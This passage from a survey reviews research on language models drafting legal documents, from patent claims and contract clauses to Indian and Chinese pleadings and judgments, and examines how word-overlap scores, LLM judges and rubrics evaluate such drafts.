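Researchers fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two spans of text from patent claims were relevant to each other. The relevant examples were pairs of spans from the same claim, or from a claim and another that depended on it. The irrelevant examples were pairs from patents in different technical classes. The researchers then had GPT-2 generate 512 claims at each of several settings, split the claims into spans and gave BERT every pair of neighbouring spans. The score was the share of pairs that BERT labelled relevant.

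The settings controlled how many of the most likely next words GPT-2 could choose from:

| Number of words to choose from | 3 | 40 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant pairs | 92.7% | 91.3% | 90.8% | 83.8% | 77.0% |

Lee and Hsiang expected the score to fall as GPT-2's choices became more random, and it did. This is reasonable evidence that the score responds to something real, but it does not show that higher-scoring claims are better. Lee and Hsiang did not compare the scores with the opinions of patent attorneys or anyone else.

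Their training pairs are a further reason for doubt, because the irrelevant pairs came from different technical classes and BERT could do well just by recognising whether two spans were about the same technology. A claim about mobile phones could get a top score even if it contradicted itself or kept repeating itself, although repetition was one of the main faults Lee and Hsiang had found by reading. They acknowledge that a very high score may mean the spans are too similar, and they leave open what range would be best.

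BERT recognised between 85% and 96% of the relevant pairs of spans from real patents, depending on the year. Many of the generated claims scored within this range, so the measure could not reliably distinguish them from granted claims. The comparison is inexact because the real pairs included spans that were not next to each other.

Lee and Hsiang had first tried to write claims with the BERT classifier by having it rank possible next spans. This failed because the classifier rated nearly every candidate as either clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant and could not identify the best one. The failure is a small example of why expertise in encoder models, which most legal NLP researchers had at the time, did not transfer easily to drafting.

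### American court opinions

In *Legal Language Modeling with Transformers*, Peric and colleagues (2020) worked with longer documents. They used 50,000 opinions from the US Circuit Courts, the federal appeals courts just below the Supreme Court. According to the survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), they trained Transformer-XL on the opinions and also fine-tuned GPT-2. Transformer-XL was designed for long texts and can reuse some of its calculations from earlier passages. They gave each model the beginning of an opinion to continue, and readers struggled to tell the results from real opinions.

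Continuing an appeals court opinion was a harder test of fluency than writing a 30-word court view, since an appeals court has to discuss facts, precedents and arguments at length. But an opinion can get the law wrong and still fool a reader. Ye and colleagues' raters gave copied court views almost full marks for fluency but would have used only half of them. A model continuing an opinion also has to make up whatever the opening leaves out, including the arguments and the result. If the opening says a defendant is challenging a police search, the model could uphold the search or rule it unlawful equally convincingly, and the test would count either as a success.

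Peric and colleagues also examined whether a machine could detect the generated text. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), a more general study of GPT-2, found that the text most likely to deceive people was the easiest for a classifier to detect. If the same is true of court opinions, generated text that seems genuine to a reader still differs measurably from what judges write.

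People's guesses became less informative as models improved. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), another survey, reports that people could identify news articles written by the largest version of GPT-3 only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It also notes that people tend to take grammatical text for human writing, although human writing is less grammatical than model output. A polished style therefore probably counted in a model's favour, regardless of the opinion's content.

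### Did the models fail because they were weak?

All of these researchers used final documents that were already public, which made the experiments possible but limited what the models could learn about drafting. Treaties, like filed contracts, leave out what each side first proposed, so they suited the aim of writing compromises but would be less helpful to a ministry preparing its opening position. A granted patent claim may likewise be narrower than the one the attorney filed, because the patent office can object to the original. Judgments instead have the problem that Mahari and colleagues found in judgment prediction, which is that the court already knew the outcome when it stated the facts.

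The strongest evidence for Explanation 1 is that these models handled long texts poorly. The treaty network could not organise a whole treaty, the court view model did badly beyond about 30 words, and GPT-2's longer claims drifted off topic. GPT-2 could process at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is only two or three pages of a contract. Fine-tuning could not have let it check a clause against a definition 20 pages earlier. Length remained a challenge for the next generation of models. Rasiah, Stern and colleagues (2023) included court view generation and documents of up to 50,000 tokens in a legal benchmark meant to be difficult for the language models of the time.

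Even here, the model may not have been the only cause. The average court view in the training data was 31 words long, so the model had fewer long examples to learn from, and longer reasons probably came from less routine cases.

Some of the other failures had simpler remedies than a stronger model. The treaty network became less repetitive after Alschner and Skougarevskiy changed the balance of the training data and filtered the output. The court view model became more accurate when Ye and colleagues gave it the charge, which any judge would have. These improvements suggest that the writing seemed weak partly because the models lacked instructions, as expected under explanation 2.

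In the patent experiment, a stronger model would have written more fluent claims, but the inventions they described still would not have existed. Lee and Hsiang would also have had no better way to judge the claims, which is the problem in explanation 3. The treaty and patent researchers both measured whether the output resembled real documents or stayed on the subject. Only Ye and colleagues asked people whether a passage was fit to use, and their texts were the shortest and most standardised.

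Explanation 1, that weak models were the main obstacle, also doesn't easily explain why there were so few experiments. By 2018 a network could usually write a usable sentence or two of legal reasoning, and by 2019 anyone with a web browser could fine-tune GPT-2. If the explanation were right, researchers should have avoided long documents and tried generating many short ones, but most kept working on classification.

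Habit (explanation 4) seems to have played a part. Two of these projects involved lawyers who had taken up neural networks. Alschner belonged to the California bar, and Lee was a company's in-house patent counsel while studying for a doctorate in computer science. At least one later researcher used text-generating models to predict rather than to draft. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* describes how Hamilton trained nine copies of GPT-2, each on the opinions of one Supreme Court justice, and used them to forecast the justices' votes.

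Contract clauses were an obvious next step for researchers who wanted to generate legal text. Many clauses are no longer than a patent claim, and *LEDGAR* had made a large number of them easily available.

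## Models fine-tuned to write contract clauses

In 2021, Aggarwal and colleagues at Adobe Research used *LEDGAR* to train CLAUSEREC, a system that finds gaps in a contract and writes clauses to fill them. Researchers in Hyderabad and a member of the Adobe team continued this work over the next two years, and a Japanese group trained a model to write terms of service. These projects are the best evidence on whether weak models (explanation 1) still held back research on drafting after 2020. The models could write fluent clauses, but contracts are so repetitive that the models may have largely reproduced their training data.

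### How CLAUSEREC wrote a missing clause

Suppose a contract has no severability clause, which keeps the rest of a contract in force if a court finds part of it invalid. CLAUSEREC handles the gap as follows:

1. A version of BERT turns each clause in the contract into a list of 768 numbers. Aggarwal and colleagues had trained it further on 250,000 contracts, partly by having it judge whether two sentences came from the same clause.
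2. The program averages these lists to get a single list for the whole contract. It does this because BERT can read only 512 tokens at a time, and contracts are usually much longer.
3. A small classifier uses the average to estimate how likely it is that a contract like this one should have a severability clause. Each type of clause has its own classifier.
4. If the estimate is above 50%, the program averages the lists for all the severability clauses in the dataset.
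5. It then averages the contract's list with the clause type's list, and a second network writes the new clause from the result, one word at a time.

The second network's input is therefore:

input = ½ × (contract average + clause type average)

The clause type average is the same for every contract, so the network's only information about a particular deal is the contract average. Those 768 numbers might distinguish a loan from a lease, but they are unlikely to preserve a party's name, a sum of money or a definition.

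To get training examples, Aggarwal and colleagues deleted a clause from each of a number of finished contracts. The rest of the contract was the input, and the deleted clause was the right answer. This got around the shortage of drafting examples, because one public contract could provide several without a lawyer writing anything. But the examples did not include the client's instructions.

Another problem with the classifiers was how the contracts were labeled. Contracts with their severability clause removed were labeled as needing one, and an equal number that never had one were labeled as not needing one. Some in the second group may have lacked the clause because the drafter forgot it, which is when a lawyer would want a recommendation. On the five clause types that Aggarwal and colleagues tested, the classifiers were right 71% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

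The researchers compared the generated clauses with a simpler retrieval method, which picked the most similar existing clause of the right type. They scored both against the deleted clause with ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words. For governing-law clauses, generation scored 0.567 and retrieval 0.499. Generation also scored higher on the other four types, by 0.061 to 0.136.

All five types were boilerplate. They covered governing law, severability, notices, signing in separate copies, and the rule that the written contract replaces earlier promises. Aggarwal and colleagues did not attempt clauses like the indemnities and limits on liability that Wang and colleagues later collected for *ACORD*.

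In one of the governing-law examples, the deleted clause chose the law of Delaware. The retrieved clause chose Illinois and added that the parties could sue only in that state's courts, which the original did not require. The generated clause chose Delaware, in shorter and more standard wording. The model may have inferred this from the rest of the contract, but Delaware is so common in American business contracts that a model could often be right by defaulting to it. Aggarwal and colleagues did not count how often the generated clauses named the right state.

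The researchers noticed that generated clauses of the same type often looked alike. They also acknowledged that people might consider retrieval safer, since it does not introduce new wording.

### Terms of service with a fairness check

Also in 2021, *Few-Shot Tuning Framework for Automated Terms of Service Generation*, by Nguyen, Shirai and Nguyen, described BART2S, which writes a section of a website's terms of service from the section's title. They fine-tuned BART on three tasks: writing the next sentence of a document, writing a section from its title, and paraphrasing sentences from the news. They had only 901 examples of the second task, the one the system was meant to perform. Leaving out these examples lowered its BLEU score from 60.07 to 57.29, while leaving out the paraphrases lowered it to 56.34. The scores are high partly because each output only had to resemble some of the 1,000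 most common texts under its title.

The new idea was to check the output for fairness. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,152 terms that a consumer project had labelled as fair or unfair. They then adjusted the generator to reduce this quantity, where G(x) is the text it writes for title x and D is the classifier's estimate that the text is fair:

log(1 − D(G(x)))

The quantity falls as D approaches 1. The classifier itself stayed fixed, and the generator changed until the classifier accepted its output.

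The classifier was right 66% of the time on terms it had not seen in training. Since 56% of the labelled terms were fair, a program that always answered "fair" would have done only about ten points worse. Yet ten people who rated the texts BART2S wrote for 30 short titles found 94% acceptable for fairness.

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The classifier was 66% accurate on company-written terms, many of them unfair. Evaluators did not object to 94% of the model's own texts, and a model that mostly produces bland standard terms could reach that figure with a poor classifier or none at all. A version of BART fine-tuned on news articles, with no fairness classifier, scored 86%. The average evaluator accepted about 28 of the 30 texts from BART2S and 26 from the news model.

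Even this small difference may come from training on legal text rather than from the classifier, because Nguyen and colleagues did not have anyone rate their generator without the classifier. The evaluators also seem to have marked down clumsy writing as unfair. BART with no further training scored 34% for grammar and 43% for fairness, though bad grammar does not make a term unfair.

The ratings therefore support only the conclusion that people who saw a title and a short text usually found nothing wrong with the text. The paper does not say whether these people were lawyers, and they could not see whether another section changed the effect of the one they were reading. Nobody rated whether the terms protected the website, which its lawyer would also want to know.

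### Clauses planned with keywords

A title or clause type conveys very little of what a drafter wants. *Graph-based Keyword Planning for Legal Clause Generation from Topics* (Joshi, Balaji and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that lets the user add keywords. In its example, a user asks for a data privacy clause and supplies the words "personal", "code" and "consent". The program expands these into a plan of ten keywords, and a language model writes the clause from the plan.

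To learn what plans look like, Joshi and colleagues ran a keyword extractor over all the *LEDGAR* clauses on each topic. It ranked up to 200 words, placing those typical of the whole topic above those peculiar to a few clauses. The plan for an existing clause was the first ten words on this list that also appeared in the clause.

A new clause has no text to take a plan from, so the researchers recorded which keywords tend to follow one another. Whenever a keyword appeared at position s in a plan, they strengthened its link to the topic and to the keyword before it by this amount:

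1 ÷ (s × number of clauses on the topic)

For example, on a topic with 200 clauses, a keyword in second place would add 1/400 to each link. To make a new plan, the program starts from the topic and repeatedly moves to a word with strong links to both the topic and the current word. If one of the user's keywords is among the best candidates, the program picks it, and otherwise it picks one of the best at random.

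The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 and BART on 387,210 clauses covering 939 topics. Training tried to minimise a loss, which they calculated by adding up the following for every clause:

−log P(clause | plan, topic)

The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the real clause, so training pushed the model to reproduce the original drafter's wording. A different clause that did the same job would have counted as a mistake.

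Some of the results were:

| Method | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| BART, given only the topic | 33.38 | 43.32 |
| GPT-2, given the plan | 39.18 | 48.24 |
| Retrieve an existing clause using the plan | 40.74 | 48.34 |
| BART, given the plan | 48.98 | 58.99 |

BART clearly beat retrieval, but GPT-2 did not. BART also did almost as well on topics with 100 to 150 training clauses as on those with thousands, so a model did not need thousands of examples of each type of standard clause.

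However, Joshi and colleagues took the plans for this test from the reference clauses, so each model that used a plan received up to ten words of the clause it was meant to write. The comparison between BART and retrieval is fair because both received the same help, but the scores do not measure how well the system would work for someone who typed two or three keywords and let the program choose the rest.

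The printed example of a tax clause shows how much of the wording the plan could supply. The model had to turn "withholding, tax, applicable, payment, agreement, pursuant, subject, made, income, employment" into a sentence. Its 18-word answer used all ten words and added only "all", "to", "this", "shall", "be", "of" and "and". The original clause also covered excise taxes, which the model left out because they were not in the plan.

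Other examples contain changes that would matter to a client. One contract stated that only two named firms were entitled to a broker's fee, but the model wrote that no broker was. In a loan agreement, the model set the interest at the prime rate "plus the applicable margin", where the original had the prime rate alone, so the borrower would probably have paid more.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a user had no way to enter such details. Even a stronger model could not have guessed the two brokers' names. Users also had only imprecise control over the wording. When a user added the keyword "law" to the plan for a severability clause, the model changed "governmental authority" to "arbitrator" and slightly altered what the clause said about the company's shares.

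### Similar contracts as precedents

The Hyderabad group then returned to CLAUSEREC's task. Joshi, Balaji and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Strategies for Clause Recommendation*, tested it on 15 types of clause and gave the model a rough equivalent of a lawyer's precedents. The program found six contracts similar to the unfinished one, averaged their lists of numbers and added the result to the input:

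| Information given to the model | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished contract | 25.52 | 11.32 |
| Unfinished contract and similar contracts | 23.30 | 8.14 |
| Unfinished contract and clause type | 38.75 | 22.96 |
| Unfinished contract, clause type and similar contracts | 39.26 | 23.05 |

ROUGE-L gives a text a higher score when more of its words occur in the same order as in the reference. Giving the model the clause type doubled its BLEU score. Adding similar contracts as well made almost no difference, and adding them without the clause type made the output worse.

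Precedents may still be useful to a drafting program. A lawyer can copy a precedent's exact words, but this model received an average of whole contracts, which had probably lost most of the wording. Joshi and colleagues also tried averaging only the clauses of the right type from the similar contracts, but BLEU rose no higher than 23.33.

Scores also varied by clause type. Given the clause type and similar contracts, the model reached a BLEU score of 32.37 on governing-law clauses but only 12.78 on clauses about amending the contract. Its median clause was also more than 50% longer than the median real one.

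### Did the models draft or recall?

*The Extent of Repetition in Contract Language* (2019) measured how much contracts repeat one another. Simonson, Broderick and Herr, who worked at the legal technology company BlackBoiler, compared 1,737 contracts with Wikipedia and a standard collection of American English. In samples of about 1.16 million words, the confidentiality agreements used 17,454 different words and Wikipedia used 78,973.

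They then took 200 confidentiality agreements and looked for each sentence's closest match among the others. A score of 1 meant two sentences used the same words, in any order, and 0 meant they had none in common. The closest matches averaged 0.79, compared with 0.59 for Wikipedia and 0.55 for the American English collection. About 12% of sentences in the agreements had a near-identical match, compared with 1.6% in Wikipedia. With only 50 agreements the figure was under 5%, so near-copies became more common as the collection grew. *LEDGAR*, with about 60,000 contracts, should contain a great many near-copies.

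Confidentiality agreements are an extreme case of repetition because, as Simonson and colleagues point out, parties rarely negotiate them in detail. The contracts between building owners and their main contractors had a more varied vocabulary. But parties reuse the kind of clauses that CLAUSEREC wrote in almost every contract, so those clauses are probably highly repetitive too.

Repeated wording could explain why generation scored higher than retrieval. Suppose every governing-law clause contains the same 20 words and another 10 of its own. If a program retrieves one of these clauses, 20 of its 30 words match the deleted clause, and its ROUGE-1 F1 score is 0.67. If a model writes only the 20 common words, they all match, and it scores 0.80 without using any information about the contract.

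The short Delaware clause fits this pattern, but the wordy clauses in the 2023 study do not. A model can also recall too much, however, and Joshi and colleagues suspect that training led the model to include as many plausible phrases as possible. None of the clause-writing papers reports searching the training contracts for the generated text, so it is unknown how many clauses were copied outright.

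Lawyers also recall standard wording, and a severability clause doesn't need to be original, but drafting involves changing that wording to suit the client. There is little evidence that these models could do this. When a clause contained something specific to the deal, such as the brokers' names, the model usually had no information about it and wrote the standard version instead.

Weak models (explanation 1) were therefore not much of an obstacle to research on standard clauses after 2020. BART and *LEDGAR* were free to download, and Joshi and colleagues ran the 2023 experiments on two ordinary graphics cards, so more groups could have done the same. For clauses that need adapting, the results do not show how good the models were, because no one gave them the instructions they would have needed, a problem closer to explanation 2.

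### A scattered literature

In their 2022 paper, Joshi and colleagues call CLAUSEREC the only previous work on generating legal text. By then other researchers had generated investment treaties, the reasons in Chinese criminal judgments, American patent claims and court opinions, and terms of service. Joshi and colleagues may have meant only contracts, but terms of service are contracts too.

Papers on legal drafting sometimes missed earlier work. The BART2S paper cited a chatbot from 1966 and a system for writing weather forecasts, but nothing on generating legal documents. Four years later, a paper on drafting Indian legal documents cited other drafting systems, but none of the work on treaties, patent claims or contract clauses described here.

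The researchers had come to drafting from international law, patents, contract software or general NLP, and they published in different places. The patent claim experiment appeared in a journal for patent specialists, and CLAUSEREC at an NLP conference. Drafting had no shared test like *LexGLUE*, which brought classification datasets together. Even the keyword planner and CLAUSEREC, which used the same dataset and shared an author, set up the problem so differently that Joshi and colleagues could not compare them directly.

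This probably slowed progress, since each group had to discover the same difficulties on its own. It also means that a paper's claim to be first is not reliable evidence of how little work existed. But even counting the overlooked papers, there are only a handful, far fewer than there are on classification.

### LexGPT

After the release of ChatGPT, Lee (2023) remarked in *LexGPT 0.1* that most language models in law were built on BERT, and that academics seldom examined GPT models for legal tasks. Lee had carried out the patent claim experiments with Hsiang and by this time worked at a law school in Taiwan. Companies were already building legal tools on GPT-3 but did not always publish the details. Lee mentions one tool whose developer could not do so because of a confidentiality agreement.

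Lee trained several GPT models from scratch on the Pile of Law, the largest with 6 billion parameters. Fine-tuning an existing model would have been easier, but Lee worried that a model trained on general text might produce non-legal text, which would be of little use to lawyers.

Lee built models that could write but tested two of them only on classification. The better one reached an F1 of 83.9 at recognising types of contract provision, compared with 88.3 for the best encoder model. On choosing the correct statement of a case's ruling from five options, the smaller model scored 49.6%, the larger one 27.6% and the best encoder 75.4%. Someone choosing a model for legal work in 2023 on these scores would have picked an encoder, which could not draft. Part of Lee's aim was to let lawyers adapt a model without programming, and turning one into a classifier was a convenient way to demonstrate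 this. But the choice also shows how the available tests shaped research.

### Fine-tuned drafting models in 2025 and 2026

*Structured Legal Document Generation in India* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) used private documents from a law firm, which earlier researchers had lacked. The dataset, VidhikDastaavej, contained 489 anonymised documents, including petitions, lease deeds and bail applications. Legal experts wrote the instructions for the 20 test documents. A language model inferred the instructions for the other 469 from the finished text, so they could not include anything the client had requested but the document left out.

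Nigam and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a general-purpose model from Meta, and continued its training on over 138,000 Indian court cases. They then fine-tuned it on the private documents. They also fine-tuned a newer model, Llama 3, on the documents alone. Three legal experts rated the drafts:

| Model | Factual accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5.66 | 5.56 |
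| Llama 2, trained on court cases | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Llama 2, trained on court cases and private documents | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 | 5.93 | 5.84 |
| Llama 3, trained on private documents | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 with a planning program | 8.07 | 7.55 |
| GPT-4o | 6.08 | 6.08 |

The scale was supposed to run from 1 to 10, so the zeros mean the experts considered the drafts worthless. Nigam and colleagues blame the dataset's size and lack of variety. That may explain why fine-tuning did not help, but not why it ruined models that had been writing passable drafts. The training probably damaged their general ability to follow instructions. Training on court cases alone had already done most of the harm to Llama 2, and judgments contain no examples of a user asking for a document and getting one.

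A similar thing happened during the development of *XLaw-JP-27B*, the open model for Japanese law. Training on 15,000 short synthetic answers cut its base model's score on a bar exam paper from 105 to 70, because the model learned to stop reasoning and gave much shorter answers. The Indian results are therefore weak evidence about the value of private drafts. A fair test would need more drafts and a training method that preserved the model's other abilities.

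The planning program worked much better. It first has the model propose section headings, which the user can edit. The model then writes and summarises one section at a time, and the program gives it the relevant summaries when it writes later sections. Alschner and Skougarevskiy had also asked users to plan their treaties by topic, but their networks wrote each article without seeing the others. Llama 3 outscored GPT-4o when it used the planning program, but GPT-4o wrote its drafts without the program, so the result doesn't show that Llama 3 was the better writer.

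Nigam, Balaramamahanthi and colleagues (2026) expanded the collection to 133 document categories in *Structured Legal Document Generation in India*, the conference version of the paper. They again found that the planning program performed substantially better than fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning did eventually help slightly in the Japanese project. The base model, a general model with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.816 out of 1 for drafting whole contracts from term sheets. Training it mainly on its own correct exam answers lowered this to 0.769. Further training on 557 reviews of contract clauses with planted problems raised it to 0.829, a gain of 0.013 over the base model on a test of only six contracts. Two larger models specialised in Japanese scored 0.759 and 0.692, below the 0.794 of Gemma 4, a general model with 12 billion parameters.

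Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 0.978. It also graded the drafts and may have favoured its own, but its lead is more than ten times the gain from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning no longer beats the best general-purpose models at drafting, at least in published tests, although in 2021 and 2022 it beat retrieval, then the obvious alternative. The distinction between fine-tuned and general-purpose models may be fading, as *Thomson* (2026) describes further training of frontier models and includes 100 drafting requests among its tests.

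A small fine-tuned model can still be the right choice for an office that cannot send client documents to an outside company, such as the notary's office in the Munich interviews. *XLaw-JP-27B* runs on a single graphics processor that a firm can keep on its premises. But most of its drafting ability came from the general-purpose model it was built on, which could already write a contract before anyone trained it on Japanese law. This favours explanation 1 over explanation 2, since a better general model improved drafting far more than any specialised legal collection researchers have tried.

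## How machine-written drafts are scored

Most of the researchers who trained models to write clauses judged the results by word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE. A clause can score well even if it means the opposite of the reference text. According to explanation 3, researchers put off work on drafting because they had no cheap way to tell a good draft from a bad one. They now have better methods, most of which use a language model as the judge.

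### One missing word

Suppose a researcher uses this sentence from a lawyer's contract as the reference:

> The Supplier shall not be liable for indirect loss arising from late delivery

One model writes the same sentence but leaves out "not". Another writes:

> The Supplier excludes liability for indirect loss caused by delay

The first draft makes the supplier pay for exactly the losses it wanted to exclude. The second has much the same effect as the reference, though a careful lawyer might ask whether "delay" covers more than late delivery.

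The F1 version of ROUGE-1 works out as:

F1 = 2 × matching words ÷ (words in the draft + words in the reference)

The reference has 13 words. The draft without "not" has 12, and they all match:

2 × 12 ÷ (12 + 13) = 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96

The other draft has ten words, but only "The", "Supplier", "for", "indirect" and "loss" match:

2 × 5 ÷ (10 + 13) = 10 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.43

ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of neighbouring words, still scores the wrong draft higher, at 0.87 against 0.29. Leaving one "not" out of a 5,000-word contract would lower its ROUGE-1 score by about 0.0001.

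BERTScore is meant to handle paraphrases. It compares the numbers that a model such as BERT assigns to each word in its context, so it can give some credit for "delay" in place of "late delivery". Several groups have checked all these scores against experts' opinions, mostly on patents. They report correlations, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. *Pat-DEVAL* (2026) covers patent descriptions and *PatentScore* (2025) covers patent claims. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, by Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), covers answers to questions about contracts, using lawyers' ratings of the answers' relevance.

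| Source | Text | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | The source's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pat-DEVAL* | Patent descriptions | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| *PatentScore* | Patent claims | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 0.82 |
| Enguehard and colleagues | Answers about contracts | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The last column calls for some caution because each group tested a method it had designed. But the older scores did badly in all three tests. *Pat-DEVAL* attributes this to the many valid ways of describing the same invention.

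Other studies found word overlap more useful. In *Towards Better Evaluation for Generated Patent Claims* (2025), word-overlap scores sometimes correlated above 0.3 with experts' ratings and did better than scores based on meaning, possibly because patent claims depend on precise wording. *Patent-CR* (2024), a study of claim revision, also found that overlap reflected quality to some extent, but no automatic score correlated above 0.25 with experts' ratings of consistency. In 2018, Ye and colleagues found fairly good agreement for the reasons in Chinese judgments, which were short and full of stock phrases. Word overlap seems to work best when there are few acceptable ways to write something, but in those cases a template would also be enough.

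Classification largely avoids this problem. People may disagree about a clause's label at first, but once they settle on one, researchers can score every later model against it with almost no extra work.

### What lawyers look for

Enguehard and colleagues asked four lawyers how they review an answer about a legal document. The lawyers typically split it into separate statements and check that each is correct, a step that would catch a missing "not." They then ask whether the correct statements are relevant and look for important omissions.

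A draft also needs to be checked for legal effect and consistency because people will act on it. Legal effect was the problem with the liability cap that Wang and colleagues' lawyer corrected. The patent experts in *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures* (2026) compared drafts for consistency between the claims and the description of the invention, as well as for completeness, clarity and legality.

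Completeness is difficult to score against a reference because the reference may be incomplete too. In *LawFlow* (2025), which studies how lawyers set up a business, a legal expert preferred one model's agreement to a law student's, partly because it had provisions for the owners' children that the students had left out. If the student's agreement had been the reference, those provisions would have lowered the model's ROUGE score. A model used to review the agreements also flagged a right of first refusal, which lets existing owners buy a share before an outsider can, for giving too little detail on how to value the share. The expert agreed that this could cause disputes.

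How well a draft fits the client's aims is even harder to judge by comparing texts. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) reports that evaluators of consumer complaints often praised the human drafts for their "strategic framing" and attention to detail. For example, two complaints could set out the same facts while only one leads with the fact most likely to win the case.

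Finally, lawyers check a document's authorities, meaning the statutes and cases it relies on. A citation to a repealed statute may differ from the correct one by a single digit, so the error would barely change a word-overlap score.

### Scoring a whole judgment

In *JuDGE*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate some of these checks. A model receives the facts of a Chinese criminal case and must write the full judgment. The dataset has 2,505 pairs of facts and judgments, 501 of them set aside for testing. Two law students reviewed each judgment, and the researchers kept only those that both students considered usable.

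The program finds the sections of the generated judgment by looking for standard phrases, such as "the court holds that". It then extracts the charges, the penalties and the statutes cited, and compares them with those in the real judgment. For a prison term or a fine, the score is:

score = 1 − |model's figure − court's figure| ÷ the larger of the two

In one of the cases, a man defrauded a victim of 81,000 yuan by promising medical help for the victim's father. The court sentenced him to 14 months in prison and fined him 20,000 yuan. If a model wrote 12 months and 10,000 yuan, it would score 0.86 for the prison term and 0.50 for the fine.

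Charges and statutes each get precision, recall and F1, as in classification. The program also compares the wording of the reasoning and the result with the original, using BERTScore and METEOR, a word-overlap score that allows for some variation in wording. That makes twelve scores in all. Some of the results were:

| Model | Prison term | Fine | Charges (F1) | Statutes (F1) | Reasoning (BERTScore) |
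|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, a general model | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned on judgments | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned and given similar cases and statutes | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LexiLaw, a legal model | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.002 | 0.73 |

Qwen usually named the right charge but had more trouble with the penalties. LexiLaw's judgments were nearly useless, and Su and colleagues suspect that its legal training had damaged its general abilities. LexiLaw cited almost none of the right statutes, yet its reasoning scored only 0.08 lower than the general model's on BERTScore. The gap was larger on METEOR, where LexiLaw's reasoning scored 0.10 and the general model's scored 0.51.

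Eight of the twelve scores concern penalties, charges or statutes. *JuDGE* takes few resources to run because most of its scoring is judgment prediction again, with the labels extracted from a longer document. This works for Chinese criminal judgments, which follow a layout set by the Supreme People's Court and end in a definite result. A program could not extract the "right answer" from a supplier's termination clause in the same way.

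The scores also leave out much of what a judge would want to know. A model could name the right charge and statutes and still give reasons that do not support the sentence. It could also lose points for proposing a lawful sentence that differs from the real one. Su and colleagues consulted judges, scholars and law students about what to measure, but did not test whether the scores agree with lawyers' opinions of the generated judgments.

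### Rubrics for pleadings

A rubric, or list of grading criteria, avoids the need for a single correct text. *PLawBench* has one for each of its 40 drafting tasks, with about 23 items on average. The model has to write either a complaint, which starts a lawsuit, or a defence, using only a client's disorganised account. These accounts average 2,574 Chinese characters and may include irrelevant details and unreasonable demands.

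For a complaint, the rubric covers items such as choosing the right court, suing the right person, calculating the sum claimed and linking the facts to evidence. For a defence, it covers objections to the court's jurisdiction, missed time limits and weaknesses in the claim for damages. Formatting accounts for less than 10% of the points. A draft's score is the share of available points it earns, after deductions.

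A draft loses ten points for each wrong citation and ten for being the wrong type of document. A draft that earned 75 points out of 100 but cited two repealed provisions would end up with 55. The drafting test in *Thomson* also checks the type of document, so a well-written letter does not score well when the user asked for a contract.

GPT-5 earned 61% of the points on complaints and 76% on defences, while the older GPT-4o earned 18% on each. Models often did worse on complaints because they followed the client's instructions too readily. For example, a model might draft a complaint for someone with no right to bring the claim, when a lawyer would have advised against suing. A word-overlap score could not detect this mistake, because the hopeless complaint would use much the same language as a sound one.

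These rubrics were not especially expensive to write. Each question in *PLawBench* took experts an average of three hours, at an estimated labour cost of just over 100 yuan, so the 40 drafting tasks would have cost a little over 4,000 yuan. Having experts grade the answers would have taken longer. The researchers tested 24 models, which produced 960 pleadings in total. At half an hour each, grading them would take an expert 480 hours, and each new model would need more grading. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge instead.

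A term sheet can also serve as a rubric, as in the Japanese test of whole contracts. But following a term sheet is only part of a lawyer's job. In *XLaw-JP-27B*, the version of the model that scored 0.829 on drafting scored only 0.240 on a separate test of contract review. The model had to identify risks in a clause from the other side and propose a revision. It did worst on clauses slanted against its client. So a model can follow instructions well and still be poor at noticing risks that the instructions don't mention.

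### When the worst defect sets the score

Adding up points can hide a fatal mistake, because a clause with perfect grammar and a clear structure earns most of them even if no court would enforce it. Narayanan and Singh therefore score a clause by its worst defect. They rate it on nine dimensions, including legal soundness, completeness and the allocation of risk, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or very likely to end in litigation). The final score is the highest of the nine:

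R(x) = max s_d(x)

Here s_d(x) is the rating of clause x on dimension d. A clause with eight ratings of 1 and one of 4 gets a final score of 4, even though its average of 1.3 would look safe.

Narayanan and Singh tested four small, inexpensive models on 22 types of clause and 34 ways in which a clause can fail, such as omitting an exception or assuming the wrong jurisdiction. They set each task for contracts between businesses, with consumers and with governments. After some failed generations, they had 8,869 scored clauses:

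| Model | Level 1 (ready to use) | Levels 4 and 5 (serious defects) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% |

Only seven clauses reached level 5. More than a third were at level 3 (ambiguous or risky), and 23% were at level 4. Consumer contracts were the hardest, often because the clause moved too much risk onto the customer. Even GPT-5.4 Nano wrote a clause that limited a provider's liability to the fees paid but did not exempt fraud and breaches of confidentiality. These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use, since each prompt targeted a particular way of failing and the test did not include the strongest models.

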